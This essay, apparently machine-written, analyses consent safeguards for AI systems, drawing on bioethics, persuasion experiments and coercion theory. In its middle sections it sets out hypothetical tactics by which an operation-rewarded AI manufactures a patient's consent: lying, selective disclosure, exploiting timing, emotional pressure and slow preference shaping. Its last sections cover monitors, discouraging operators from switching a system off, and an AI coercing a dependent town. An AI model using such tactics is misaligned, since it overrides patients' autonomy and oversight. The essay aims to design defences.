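Like people who accept agreements online, surgical patients rarely understand the details of what they consent to, yet their consent seems to work. Nissenbaum argues that patients sign because they trust the system around the form, including the surgeon's long training, certification, oversight by peers and professional codes. Online, people have only the agreement itself to rely on. An AI company could likewise copy a hospital's consent form exactly and have none of the hospital's safeguards. A specification could list the safeguards that must exist before a signature counts.

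New technologies often create settings that have no norms yet. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis describes how contextual integrity theory handles these cases in two steps. The first is to find a familiar setting that resembles the new one, as scholars did when they compared search engines with public libraries. Any departure from that setting's norms is suspect. The second is to ask whether the departure nevertheless serves general moral and political values, or the purposes of the setting. If a hospital is the right comparison for a brain implant, sending the implant's data to a neurologist is fine, but sending it to the patient's employer is suspect even if she ticked a consent box.

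Like Davidad's prediction-error test, this procedure starts from what is usual. But its second step could approve an unprecedented film that cures depression, which Davidad's test would forbid. The drawback is that this step is almost entirely moral judgement. Diamantis cites critics who say that conscientious analysts could reach different conclusions from the same facts, and he predicts that in court this uncertainty would favour companies over individuals. An AI developer that could choose the comparison for its own product would have a similar advantage.

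### Consequences that nobody can describe

In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2001) argued that even in a well-run hospital, people consent to things only under a description, and their consent doesn't automatically extend to the consequences or finer details. Someone may agree to a genetic test without agreeing to receive bad news, if nobody explained what a positive result would mean. O'Neill concluded that people give free and informed consent to rather little, so consent can't justify much.

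O'Neill (2003), in *Some limits of informed consent*, didn't want to abandon informed consent. She argued that it is valuable because it gives assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the patient. Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, added that consent can't be fully specific and that more specific consent is not always better. They too treated consent as a waiver. Wilson (2007), in *Is respect for autonomy defensible?*, agreed that O'Neill had exposed a serious problem in how medical ethicists think about autonomy and consent, but found her solution inadequate.

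*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) extends the worry to generative AI. In its example, a voice actor lets a company use recordings of his voice for audiobooks. The resulting model could also make his voice deliver hate speech, endorse a politician or give financial advice. Stating a purpose in the permission addresses part of this, because hate speech is plainly outside "audiobooks", but the actor has no way to enforce the limit.

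Withdrawing consent is a harder problem, because once the recordings have shaped a model's parameters, removing their influence may require retraining the whole model, and even that may leave traces. Pistilli and Trevelin also point out that consent can reduce a person's later options. For example, someone who shares their financial history may help build a lending algorithm that later denies them credit.

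Feinberg had a good reply to part of this argument. If every false belief about consequences made a choice involuntary, nobody who lost a bet could have made it voluntarily. People can consent to a gamble without knowing the result, so a patient can agree to "an operation that surgeons have never tried on a person, and that could leave you unable to speak". The reply is weaker when nobody knows even what kinds of outcome are possible. For such cases, a specification could make consent expire unless the person renews it, and require the system to be able to undo what it has done. Applying either rule would take little moral judgement, though the second would rule out most uses of personal data in training.

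### Stronger proof for greater harm

Overriding a competent adult's valid consent for their own good is paternalism. Feinberg warned that a state would inevitably misuse the power to declare someone's philosophy of life unsound and stop them living by it. The same concern applies to an AI system that serves millions of people. Arneson replies that no right is absolute. Some interferences are slight, such as seat belt laws, and the good at stake can be enormous, so he considers an absolute ban on paternalism fanatical.

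A limit is less paternalistic if it binds only the AI system, because the patient can still look for a human surgeon. That matters less as AI systems take over more of medicine, since a refusal by all of them amounts to a ban.

Feinberg's own theory is a middle position in which consent decides, but must meet a higher standard when more is at stake. A perfectly voluntary choice would require a competent person who was free of coercion, manipulation and ignorance, and who was not tired, in pain or in the grip of a strong emotion. Hardly anyone makes such a choice, so Feinberg required only that a choice be voluntary enough, with a threshold that rises with the gravity, probability and irrevocability of the harm. If someone is about to spread cherry jam on toast thinking it is strawberry, a bystander may tell them but not restrain them. If they are pouring arsenic on their eggs, the bystander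 should stop them until it is clear that they know what it is. Feinberg also suggested stricter standards of evidence for grave or irrevocable harms.

He tested the idea with the case of a patient who asks for a drug that his doctor says will injure him. If the patient wrongly insists that the drug is harmless, he hasn't chosen the injury, and the state may back the doctor's refusal. If he says that the pleasure is worth the risk, the state should normally let him take it. If he says that he wants to injure himself, the answer is strange enough to justify an inquiry. But the state must let him go ahead unless there is independent evidence that his judgment is impaired, or someone else needs protection.

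A short calculation, not Feinberg's, shows how a machine might apply a sliding standard of proof. Let q be the system's probability that the consent is valid, and suppose that acting on invalid consent is h times as bad as refusing valid consent. Acting has the lower expected loss when

q > h / (h + 1).

With invented values, the threshold is 80 per cent for a haircut (value 4), 95 per cent for an experimental operation (19) and 99.9 per cent for a permanent change to the brain (999). The table compares this standard with the other positions, assuming the person has agreed.

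| Position | Haircut | Experimental operation | Permanent change to the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid consent is enough | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Some limits are unwaivable | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden if it destroys the power to refuse |
| Care and loyalty | Allowed | Allowed if it serves the patient and the surgeon discloses any conflict of interest | Same test, but much harder to apply |
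| Norms of the setting | Allowed at a barber's | Allowed with the usual research safeguards | Suspect until someone justifies it |
| Sliding standard | Allowed at 80% confidence | Allowed at 95% | Allowed at 99.9% |

A nod in the barber's chair is enough for the haircut, since hair grows back. For the experimental operation, the system might give the patient a week to think, ask her to explain the risks in her own words, and have someone outside the trial check that nobody is pressuring her. The brain change would require repeating all of these steps several times over months.

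Unlike Mill's limit, the sliding standard never forbids a crossing outright, because the threshold stays below 100 per cent however large h becomes. But it might still prevent one in practice. If the best available checks can make the system only 99 per cent sure that a consent is valid, the system can't perform the brain change until someone invents better checks.

The sliding standard needs less moral judgement than a duty of care or the norms of a setting, because the system only has to estimate how bad and how permanent a mistake would be. The system must not raise h just because it thinks the patient's goal isn't worth the risk. Feinberg rejected raising it for that reason as a compromise with paternalism.

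O'Neill's objection remains even with stronger proof of consent, because a patient can be entirely free and competent and still agree to a brain change whose effects nobody understands. A reversible trial would help where the technology allows it. If a stimulator could imitate the change for a few months, and the patient could switch it off at any time, her decision to leave it on would provide the kind of evidence that Mill thought a slave's staying never could. This assumes that the stimulator doesn't itself remove her wish to switch it off.

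## Whether an AI could manufacture consent without crossing the boundary

Strict checks on consent don't help much if the system that needs the consent can also produce it. Suppose a hospital's AI system performs operations, and its developers reward it for each successful one that the patient agreed to. Of every 100 patients who read a neutral leaflet about a certain operation, 40 agree to have it. If the system talks to them persuasively instead, 70 agree. The system never operates without permission, but it gets more reward when it persuades patients than when it gives them the leaflet.

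Neither measure of boundary crossing detects the persuasion. Words reach the patient through her eyes and ears, so they don't count as infiltration in Critch's sense, and Davidad's prediction-error test allows familiar kinds of persuasion. The incision crosses the patient's boundary, but by then she has agreed to it. The system can therefore get her to agree to crossings she would have refused after reading the leaflet, without breaking the boundary rule or the permission rule.

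A system could manufacture consent without planning to, because training that rewards permitted operations tends to reinforce whatever wording comes before a "yes". In his exchange with Davidad, Lakin suggested that other agents are sovereign, from your point of view, only to the extent that you lack information about their internal state. In the extreme case he raised, where you could scan someone's brain in detail and simulate it, the boundary abstraction would no longer hold. A system with such a simulation could test a thousand ways of asking and use one that gets the patient to agree. Her decision process would run normally throughout, so on a loose reading of Critch's view she would have opened the boundary herself.

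### Five ways to get a yes

Ruth, an invented patient, has a small, slow-growing tumour. She can have it removed now, or have a scan every six months and an operation only if it grows. Both choices are reasonable, but the hospital's system is rewarded only if she has the operation.

| Tactic | What the system does | Would it invalidate consent given to a human surgeon? |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Says the tumour will probably spread within a year, though it puts the chance at 10 per cent | Yes |
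| Selective disclosure | Says truthfully that the operation usually succeeds, and leaves out the scans | Yes |
| Choice of moment | Explains everything accurately, but late on the night Ruth's sister dies of cancer | Usually not, unless Ruth is too distressed to weigh the decision |
| Emotional pressure | Asks her to picture her grandchildren at her funeral | Sometimes |
| Gradual change of preferences | Spends six months of friendly daily chats making her less tolerant of uncertainty, then offers the operation | Probably not |

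Selective disclosure involves no lie, and whether it matters depends on the relationship. Someone selling a car can usually keep quiet about a cheaper one down the road, but a surgeon can't withhold the scans, because patients rely on surgeons to tell them about reasonable alternatives.

Emotional pressure is harder to judge because Ruth's family is a good reason to care about her health. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion has transparent goals and gives people facts and reasons they can examine. Manipulation gets around a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. By this standard, a surgeon may mention the grandchildren while explaining the odds, but may not use them to keep Ruth from thinking about the odds.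 Akbulut and colleagues also hold that manipulation does some harm even when it fails, because it disrespects the person's autonomy. But whether someone tried to manipulate Ruth can't be the test for her consent, since a failed attempt may leave her decision entirely her own.

The human rule about timing seems too lenient for an AI system. A surgeon who raises an operation on a terrible day has probably just been careless, but a system that talks to Ruth every day could learn when her judgment is weakest and always ask then. Hospitals could require important requests to be made at a time the patient has chosen, which would be easy to check.

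Gradual change is the hardest case. Ruth believes nothing false, is competent, and now wants the operation. Other people's influence can't by itself invalidate her consent, because everyone's preferences come partly from other people. Critch argues that preferences tend to drift towards those of people nearby and that this helps societies hold together, so he considers the plasticity of preferences a feature of how humans cooperate. The system's conduct is objectionable because it shaped the preference and then collected the reward for satisfying it. A reasonable rule would reject consent when the party that needs it has deliberately cultivated the wish behind it. This would be hard to prove, since six months of friendly conversation might contain no sentence that anyone could object to.

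### How persuasive AI systems are

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which covers four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. Ordinary people recruited as persuaders moved agreement by 4.7 percentage points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid preparation, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

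The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people could barely tell when a partner was giving them false information.

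In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition.

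*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a choice of what to receive, which is closer to consent. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue, in which the researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored.

| How people chose a book | Share who chose a sponsored one |
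|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, in neutral language | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% |

Labels didn't make a statistically significant difference to persuasion. When the chatbot hid its purpose, only 15 per cent of people reported any bias.

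*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) describes chatbots designed to extract personal details from users. The most effective chatbots were sociable and used reciprocity, and they also made users least aware of the privacy risk. Their approach resembles the six months of friendly chats with Ruth, though over a much shorter time.

### Consent to treatment

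The most relevant medical trial, reported in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a chatbot made parents more likely to agree to a vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. The trial randomly assigned 180 school classes in China to either usual care or two weeks' access to a chatbot about HPV. Among the 2,671 parents analysed, 7.1 per cent of those offered the chatbot had their daughters vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8 per cent of the others. Of the 92 girls in the chatbot group who were vaccinated or booked, only 17 had received the vaccine by the end of the trial.

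Parents' stated willingness to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The chatbot may have helped parents act on a willingness they already had. Parents who used it also learned more about HPV, and 49.1 per cent of them consulted a health professional about the vaccine, against 17.6 per cent with usual care. This looks much more like informing people than manufacturing their consent, since an AI trying to manufacture consent would have little reason to send half of its users to someone who might disagree with it.

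Chatbots also do not always outperform ordinary information. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025), another randomised trial about HPV, found that well-designed public health messages may raise parents' intentions to vaccinate at least as much as a three-minute chatbot conversation does.

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies, some about fictitious health supplements, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The AI had a hidden goal, and in one condition it was also instructed to use manipulative techniques. In the health studies, more people changed their minds about which supplement was better after talking to the AI in this condition than after reading static information cards. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how many people gave up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement or asked to consult a health adviser.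 In the financial studies, by contrast, people who had talked to the AI were more likely to invest their own bonus. A result about money is therefore weak evidence about medicine. The health result may also partly reflect the model's safety training, which seems to have made it repetitive on medical topics.

In the conversations about public policy, the AI used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3 per cent of its replies when told to, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only the hidden goal. Yet the two versions were about equally persuasive, and appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less persuasion. A monitor that counted manipulative phrases would probably miss a good deal of effective influence on patients like Ruth.

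### From a changed mind to an invalid consent

A shift in attitudes doesn't show that anyone's consent was invalid. A patient who learns from her doctor that an operation is safer than she thought should become more willing to have it. The experiments show that AI systems can produce agreement, which is necessary for manufacturing consent, but whether the agreement is valid depends on how they produced it.

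Attitudes are also a poor guide to what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports that the effects on support for a petition and on signing it were uncorrelated. The parents in China acted more often without reporting more willingness to act. Someone might tell a researcher that an operation sounds sensible and still refuse it. None of these experiments tested consent to surgery, and an ethics board probably wouldn't approve an experiment that manipulated patients into agreeing to an operation.

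The choice of books comes closer because people made an actual decision. After persuasion, 61.2 per cent chose a sponsored book, compared with 26.8 per cent when the chatbot only listed those books first. This suggests that more than half of the sponsored choices in the first group would not have happened without the persuasion, but nobody can tell which ones. A specification that checks consents one at a time has the same problem, because the record of a manufactured "yes" looks like the record of any other.

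Salvi and colleagues also offered people a dollar instead of their book, and only about a third kept the book. After learning which books were sponsored, most of these people still kept theirs, although the share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade. This is mildly reassuring, but the people who kept their books didn't learn which one they would have chosen without the persuasion. Satisfaction afterwards is also weak evidence when the process that led to the choice may have shaped the preference.

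The effects of persuasion fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. This fading helps in politics, where voters can change their minds at the next election, but it helps less with surgery, where consent only has to last until the operation. If Ruth loses her enthusiasm afterward, the surgeon can't restore the tissue.

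The effects of persuasion fade, which supports a waiting period before irreversible operations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36 and 42 per cent of an AI's initial persuasive effect remained after a month. If medical decisions behave like political attitudes, waiting a month would remove more than half of the effect. The system would also have to stop talking to Ruth about the operation during the wait, or it could persuade her again.

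### Banning communication

Davidad proposed banning communication between autonomous superhuman systems and people. To enforce the ban, he suggested that AI systems of roughly human ability, isolated from the outside world, examine each action a superhuman system proposes and reject any they could interpret as a meaningful message.

A ban would stop all five tactics if the filter worked, though a superhuman system might find signals that affect people but that a weaker AI wouldn't recognize as messages. The ban would also stop the system from explaining the operation to Ruth or asking whether she wants it, so her consent would depend on someone else doing both.

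*«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes Davidad's proposal to keep superintelligent capabilities in a box and take out only plans for limited tasks that verifiably meet safety criteria. People would still have to read the plans that the system wrote. A treatment plan with three pages on the benefits of surgery and one line on scans could influence a surgeon, who would then influence Ruth. A strict format for plans would reduce this risk.

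It is also unclear which systems the ban would cover. If "superhuman" means more persuasive in writing than the best humans available, the experiments suggest that ordinary chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people use each week, already qualify. One commenter told Davidad that a ban was probably not an option, because companies and countries already use such systems against one another in economic competition.

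Limiting how much and how fast the system writes would be a milder measure. In the experiments, this removed the AI's advantage over trained debaters. But those debaters still moved people by almost 10 points, and people who talked to the restricted AI felt they had learned less, which is a serious drawback for a frightened patient with many questions.

### Testing for deception

The criterion that Davidad suggested comes from Mariven's essay *What counts as a lie?*, which defines deception as "misinformation on expectation". Under this definition, a statement is deceptive if the speaker expects it to make the listener more surprised to learn what the speaker believes is true.

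To put this in symbols, let p(x) be the system's probability for each possible state x of Ruth's tumour, q(x) Ruth's probability before the system speaks, and q′(x) her probability afterwards. If the system knows what Ruth believes, its statement is deceptive when

Σ p(x) log₂(1/q′(x)) > Σ p(x) log₂(1/q(x)).

Each side is Ruth's expected surprise in bits. Suppose the system is 90 per cent sure that the tumour will stay harmless, and Ruth is 70 per cent sure. The system tells her about three patients whose tumours spread, and her confidence falls to 40 per cent. Her expected surprise rises from 0.64 bits to 1.26, so the statement is deceptive even though every word is true. The test also doesn't require an intention to mislead, which is helpful for an AI whose intentions nobody can inspect.

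An example in Mariven's essay shows why the truth matters more than agreement between speaker and listener. A man describes strange heart symptoms to a cardiologist, expecting her to become confident of a diagnosis he considers unlikely. Her beliefs move away from his, but he hasn't deceived her, because he expects them to move closer to the truth.

In Ruth's case, the criterion clearly covers the lie and many half-truths. It can fail to cover a pure omission, because saying nothing about the scans may leave her beliefs as wrong as before. Thormann quotes a definition by Dung that handles omission better, because it includes behaviour that keeps someone from acquiring true beliefs, if the behaviour occurs because their ignorance serves the system's goals. Neither definition covers an accurate explanation given on a terrible night, or six months of making Ruth dislike uncertainty. Emotional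 pressure counts as deception only if it distorts her beliefs, for example by making her overestimate the risk.

The criterion must also be limited to a specific question. If it covers all of Ruth's beliefs, the system could mislead her slightly about the tumour and make up for it with twenty accurate facts about the hospital. That would be easy for a system that makes 37 claims in a conversation. And because the criterion uses the system's own beliefs, a system that sincerely overestimates the danger would pass.

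### Giving no credit for persuasion

Designers could remove the reward for persuading instead of identifying every bad tactic. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a way to train a system so that it gains nothing by influencing a "delicate" part of the world. The paper calls something delicate if it is easy to manipulate and it is hard to say what it should be. Its examples include people's preferences and political beliefs. Ruth's agreement fits this description well.

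The hospital's system can affect its reward along two causal paths:

- What it says → Ruth's agreement → an operation takes place → reward
- How carefully it operates → the operation succeeds → reward

Ordinary training gives credit for both. A path-specific objective gives credit only for the second path, by calculating the reward as if Ruth's agreement were what it would have been under some default action, such as handing her the leaflet. If R(a, Z) is the reward when the system does a and the patient's answer is Z, the two objectives are

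ordinary = E[R(a, Z_a)]

path-specific = E[R(a, Z_default)],

where Z_a is the answer the patient gives after the system does a. Using the earlier agreement rates, suppose that careful operations succeed 90 per cent of the time and careless ones 80 per cent. The scores per 100 patients are then:

| What the system does | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the leaflet, operates carelessly | 32 | 32 |
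| Gives the leaflet, operates carefully | 36 | 36 |
| Persuades, operates carelessly | 56 | 32 |
| Persuades, operates carefully | 63 | 36 |

Under the ordinary objective, a careless but persuasive surgeon scores higher than a careful one who informs people fairly. Under the path-specific objective, only the quality of the surgery affects the score. This holds whether the system would have lied, chosen a bad moment or slowly changed Ruth's preferences, as long as the designers count those preferences as delicate too. This is a big advantage over a test for deception.

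Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The short way is worth 10 points and the long way is worth 1, but a person is standing in the short way. A normal agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. With the path-specific objective, the agent calculates its reward as if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

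That flexibility is mostly desirable, because the surgical system should respond when Ruth decides for herself. But Farquhar and colleagues tested an agent that sometimes acted at random. If it pushed the person in by accident, it then deliberately took the short way. A surgical system that accidentally frightened Ruth into agreeing would likewise operate, so even with this objective, someone still needs to check whether her consent is valid.

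The method also depends on the delicate thing being "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. In a simulation of a news recommender, the path-specific objective slowed the change in users' preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy. Preferences still drifted because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, even when recommendations were random. *The limits of corrigibility* similarly argues that related techniques at best turn an AI's manipulation of people into a random walk. For Ruth, a random push is better than a steady push towards surgery, but it could still determine her choice.

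Choosing the default is difficult too. If the default were silence, no patient in the calculation would agree, every score would be zero, and the system would have no reason to operate carefully. If it were a leaflet, the leaflet's author would have a lot of influence. A hospital could estimate the leaflet's effect on a single decision with an ordinary experiment. But Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments aren't enough for effects that build up over many steps, such as six months of conversation, so designers would need a simulation or further assumptions about how people change.

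Finally, a system that gains nothing from Ruth's agreement has no incentive to explain the operation well, so she might understand it poorly, even if it would save her life.

### A neutral party to inform and ask

A separate person or AI system could explain the options to Ruth and record her answer. This neutral party should receive the same reward whatever she decides, and the surgical system should not be able to talk to her about the operation beforehand. This arrangement would complement a path-specific objective, because the neutral party's explanation could serve as the default. It would also make a ban on communication more practical.

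Nobody in the boundaries debate seems to have worked out this proposal in detail. The nearest idea in *The limits of corrigibility* is to use adversarial agents that reveal any dark secrets about an outcome. Such an agent would probably tell Ruth about the scans. But if its reward depended on changing her mind, it would have a reason to manipulate her into refusing. Rewarding the neutral party for how well Ruth understands her options seems better. After the explanation, she could answer factual questions written by someone other than the neutral party, whose score would depend on her answers and not on her decision.

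The experiment with books suggests that the two roles are worth separating, because the warning and the "Sponsored" labels did little to weaken the chatbot's influence. Telling Ruth that the system profits from operations may therefore help her much less than giving her information from a source that doesn't.

The neutral party would still need its own sources, because if the surgical system supplied the estimates of risk, the system could mislead Ruth through it. The neutral party might also meet Ruth too late, after six months of daily chats had already changed what she wanted. She would then give a well-informed answer based on her new preferences.

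Patients could also learn to protect themselves. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes an exercise in which people play the part of a language model during its training. AI systems were then less successful overall at persuading them to donate, make a payment or choose a hotel than at persuading people who hadn't done the exercise. Such exercises could supplement other safeguards, but they won't help someone who is exhausted or in pain, and they might make some patients distrust good advice.

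### Protecting the decision to correct an AI

Critch offers a narrower protection, and credits Garrabrant with suggesting it. Under this condition, a corrigible system must largely leave alone people's thinking about whether to correct it. The condition covers interference with their perceptions, actions or thoughts. In the hospital, the system could argue for the operation, but it couldn't try to talk Ruth out of complaining about the operation or its operators out of switching it off.

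This would limit the damage when other safeguards fail, because people who can still think clearly about correcting a system can fix its mistakes for later patients. It would do little for Ruth once her operation is over. It would protect her better if it also covered her thinking about getting a second opinion or withdrawing consent, since she can do both before surgery.

Critch's mathematics, as it stands, can't enforce the condition, because an argument against switching the system off would add nothing to infiltration, just like the argument for surgery. Another of his ideas might help. People plan with simplified pictures of the world, and an AI that makes those pictures less reliable for prediction damages their ability to choose actions for the effects they want. Critch counts this as a kind of boundary violation. It would cover telling the operators that a working off switch is broken,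 or telling Ruth that her tumour is about to spread. It wouldn't cover making the operators so fond of the system that they no longer want to switch it off.

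## When pressure or dependence makes agreement coerced

Unlike persuasion, which changes what a person believes or wants, pressure changes what happens to them if they refuse. Suppose the hospital's system tells Ruth, the patient with the slow-growing tumour, that it will stop her six-monthly scans unless she has the operation. She understands her situation perfectly, and agreeing may be her most sensible choice, but her agreement seems worthless as permission to operate. Yet people often attach conditions to their help without coercing anyone, as when a surgeon refuses to operate without an anaesthetic.

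### Threats, offers and baselines

Threats and offers have the same form, in which one party will do something if and only if the other does as asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* notes that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. To tell the two apart, philosophers compare what happens to someone who refuses with a baseline, meaning how things would go without the proposal. If r is the value to her of refusing and b is the value of the baseline, the proposal is a threat when

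r < b.

A robber's victim gets hurt if she refuses, whereas without the robber she would have kept both her money and her health. Turning down a package holiday leaves a person no worse off than before, so the salesman has only made an offer.

The baseline can be what the person expects or what others owe them, and these can differ. Kiener, in *Coercion*, quotes the standard example from a 1969 article by Nozick. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day he promises to skip the next day's beating if and only if the slave does a certain task. Suppose a day with a beating is worth −10 to the slave and a day without one is worth 0.

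| Baseline | b | r | The proposal is |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the slave expects | −10 | −10 | An offer |
| What the owner owes him | 0 | −10 | A threat |

Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the owner is threatening him. In another of Nozick's cases, an addict's usual dealer stops accepting money and demands that the addict beat someone up. Nobody owes the addict drugs, but he would prefer things to go on as usual, so this is a threat too. If the police arrest the dealer, the addict no longer expects a supply. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* explains that if a new dealer then makes the same demand, it is an offer by the standard of expectation, though an immoral one. A provider of AI services that people already rely on is more like the usual dealer.

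Preferences are a weak basis for choosing a baseline. The philosopher Michael Gorr asked why they should matter only when the two baselines differ. But if preferences always mattered, an electricity company that cut off people who didn't pay would be coercing every customer who preferred free electricity.

### What others owe the person

Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is the usual starting point for later work on coercion, based his test for it on what others owe the person under pressure. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave her worse off than she ought to be, usually because the proposer would violate her rights. The threat coerces her only if she has no reasonable choice but to give in. The threat of a beating might leave her no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, though it wouldn't excuse her for committing murder.

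If the hospital owes Ruth her scans, Wertheimer's test gives the right answer in her case. Its main difficulty is that applying it requires a prior theory of rights. A gang that threatens to destroy a shop unless the owner pays protection money is coercing her. By this test, a just state that threatens to confiscate her property unless she pays her taxes arguably isn't, even if she feels the same pressure. People who disagree about what the state may tax will therefore disagree about whether its threats to collect taxes are coercive. This is awkward for a boundary specification, which was supposed to avoid such disputes.

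Some philosophers have tried to define coercion without appealing to rights. Feinberg measured the pressure on the person. But by that measure, a threat to pat someone on the back could be coercive if they dreaded it enough, and so could a very tempting offer. Olsaretti asks whether a threat would leave people unacceptably badly off, judged by an objective list of needs. Her approach would be easier to build into a specification, because Davidad's constructive goals already amount to a short list of this kind.

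Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, gives two cases that count against judging consent by pressure alone. A customer wants to get into a club's VIP area. In the first case, he says he will stop coming if the owner refuses. In the second, he says he will spread false rumours about the club. Either way, the club would lose $1,000 it can't afford to lose, so the owner lets him in. Although the pressure is the same, the consent is valid only in the first case, because customers are free to take their business elsewhere but not to slander people. Maastricht University's *What is coercion?*, a summary of a law thesis, argues that the line between free and coerced consent is factual and can be identified objectively. Dougherty's cases make this hard to accept unless the relevant facts include people's rights.

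Dougherty proposes that consent normally fails if the person gave it to avoid a penalty for refusing and has a legitimate complaint about that penalty, even if nobody made a threat. In one of his cases, Fearful learns from a reliable source that Menace smashes people's glasses if they refuse to be pinched. Fearful lets Menace pinch him, and the consent is invalid although Menace has said nothing. Similarly, an AI system known for cutting off people who refused its requests would not need to threaten anyone, and a monitor that searched its messages for threats would find none.

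### Protecting the fallback

Critch approaches the problem through bargaining theory, which usually treats each side's fallback, meaning what it gets if the talks fail, as a fixed number. In practice, one side can often change the other's fallback. John Nash acknowledged this limitation in 1953, three years after publishing his solution to the bargaining problem. Critch argues that people can have a meaningful walk-away price only if they have somewhere safe to walk away to, and for many people that place is home.

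Boundaries can provide this safety. If both sides have strong physical boundaries, each can disengage and live on what it has inside. A social convention against attacking people at home has the same effect. If neither exists, Critch suggests asking whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before they knew which side they would be on.

Suppose a farmer can live on her own land, which is worth 10 to her. A company offers her a deal worth 6, which includes letting it put a monitoring implant under her skin.

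| | Fallback protected | Company poisons her well first |
|---|---|---|
| Value of refusing | 10 | 2 |
| Value of the deal | 6 | 6 |
| What she does | Refuses | Accepts |
| Where she ends up | 10 | 6 |

In the second case she ends up 4 worse off than she started, but judged only by her options on the day she signs, she gains 4. The company also has a strong incentive to poison the well. Beforehand, it would have to offer her slightly more than 10, and afterwards slightly more than 2 is enough. If its costs are in the same units, it could spend almost 8 on the poisoning and still come out ahead. A specification therefore has to account for how her alternatives came about, as well as what they are when she agrees.

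The philosopher David Zimmerman's island case has the same structure. An employer stops anyone from building boats to leave an island, then offers a destitute islander work for a pittance. Zimmerman calls the offer coercive because he compares the job with what the islander could have had without the employer's interference, which might be a better life on the mainland. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry suggests that the coercion lies in blocking the boats, not in the offer. This dispute may be only about words, since both descriptions focus on the boats.

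Critch's solution is seriously limited because boundaries protect only the part of a fallback that lies inside them. The company has to cross the farmer's fence to poison her well. But it could weaken her just as much by buying every business that might employ her, or by cutting off her food supplies, which on Davidad's test wouldn't cross her boundary. Most people don't own a farm, and their fallback consists mainly of jobs, shops and power stations outside their boundaries.

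### Dependence without a threat

In a harder case, nobody attacks anyone's fallback. Imagine a town where an AI system has run the farms, the power supply and the waterworks for twenty years. It has done this well, and the residents have forgotten how to do it themselves. The system now proposes new terms that require every adult to have a monitoring implant, and it will stop work if the town declines. The old arrangement was worth 15 to each resident, the new one is worth 6, and life without the system would now be worth 2, so the residents agree.

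A boundary rule that ignores omissions permits all of this. The proposal is ordinary speech, stopping work is an omission, and the residents have consented to the implants, which are the only boundary crossing. A test that starts from the residents' present condition doesn't protect them, just as it doesn't protect the prisoner whose walls already exist.

The result depends heavily on how the rule defines "no action". Suppose that if the system had never existed, the residents would have kept their skills and their lives would have been worth 10.

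| What would happen without the proposal | b | r | The proposal is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system carries on as before | 15 | 2 | A threat |
| The system never existed | 10 | 2 | A threat |
| The system does nothing from today | 2 | 2 | An offer |

Ignoring omissions amounts to choosing the last row, but the other two baselines also have problems. If the system must carry on as before, no provider can ever raise a price or leave. If the comparison is with a world where the system never existed, it could demand almost anything from a resident whose life it once saved, because without it she would be dead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer thought that different claims about coercion call for different baselines. This seems sensible, but whoever writes the specification must then choose a baseline for each kind of case.

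Theories that tie coercion to threats have trouble with dependence. *Coercive Wage Offers* notes that on recent theories of this kind, employers clearly don't coerce workers into taking jobs, however badly the workers need them. On Zimmerman's approach, the system would count as coercive if it had bought up the spare generators or discouraged people from training as engineers, but probably not if it had simply provided a better service.

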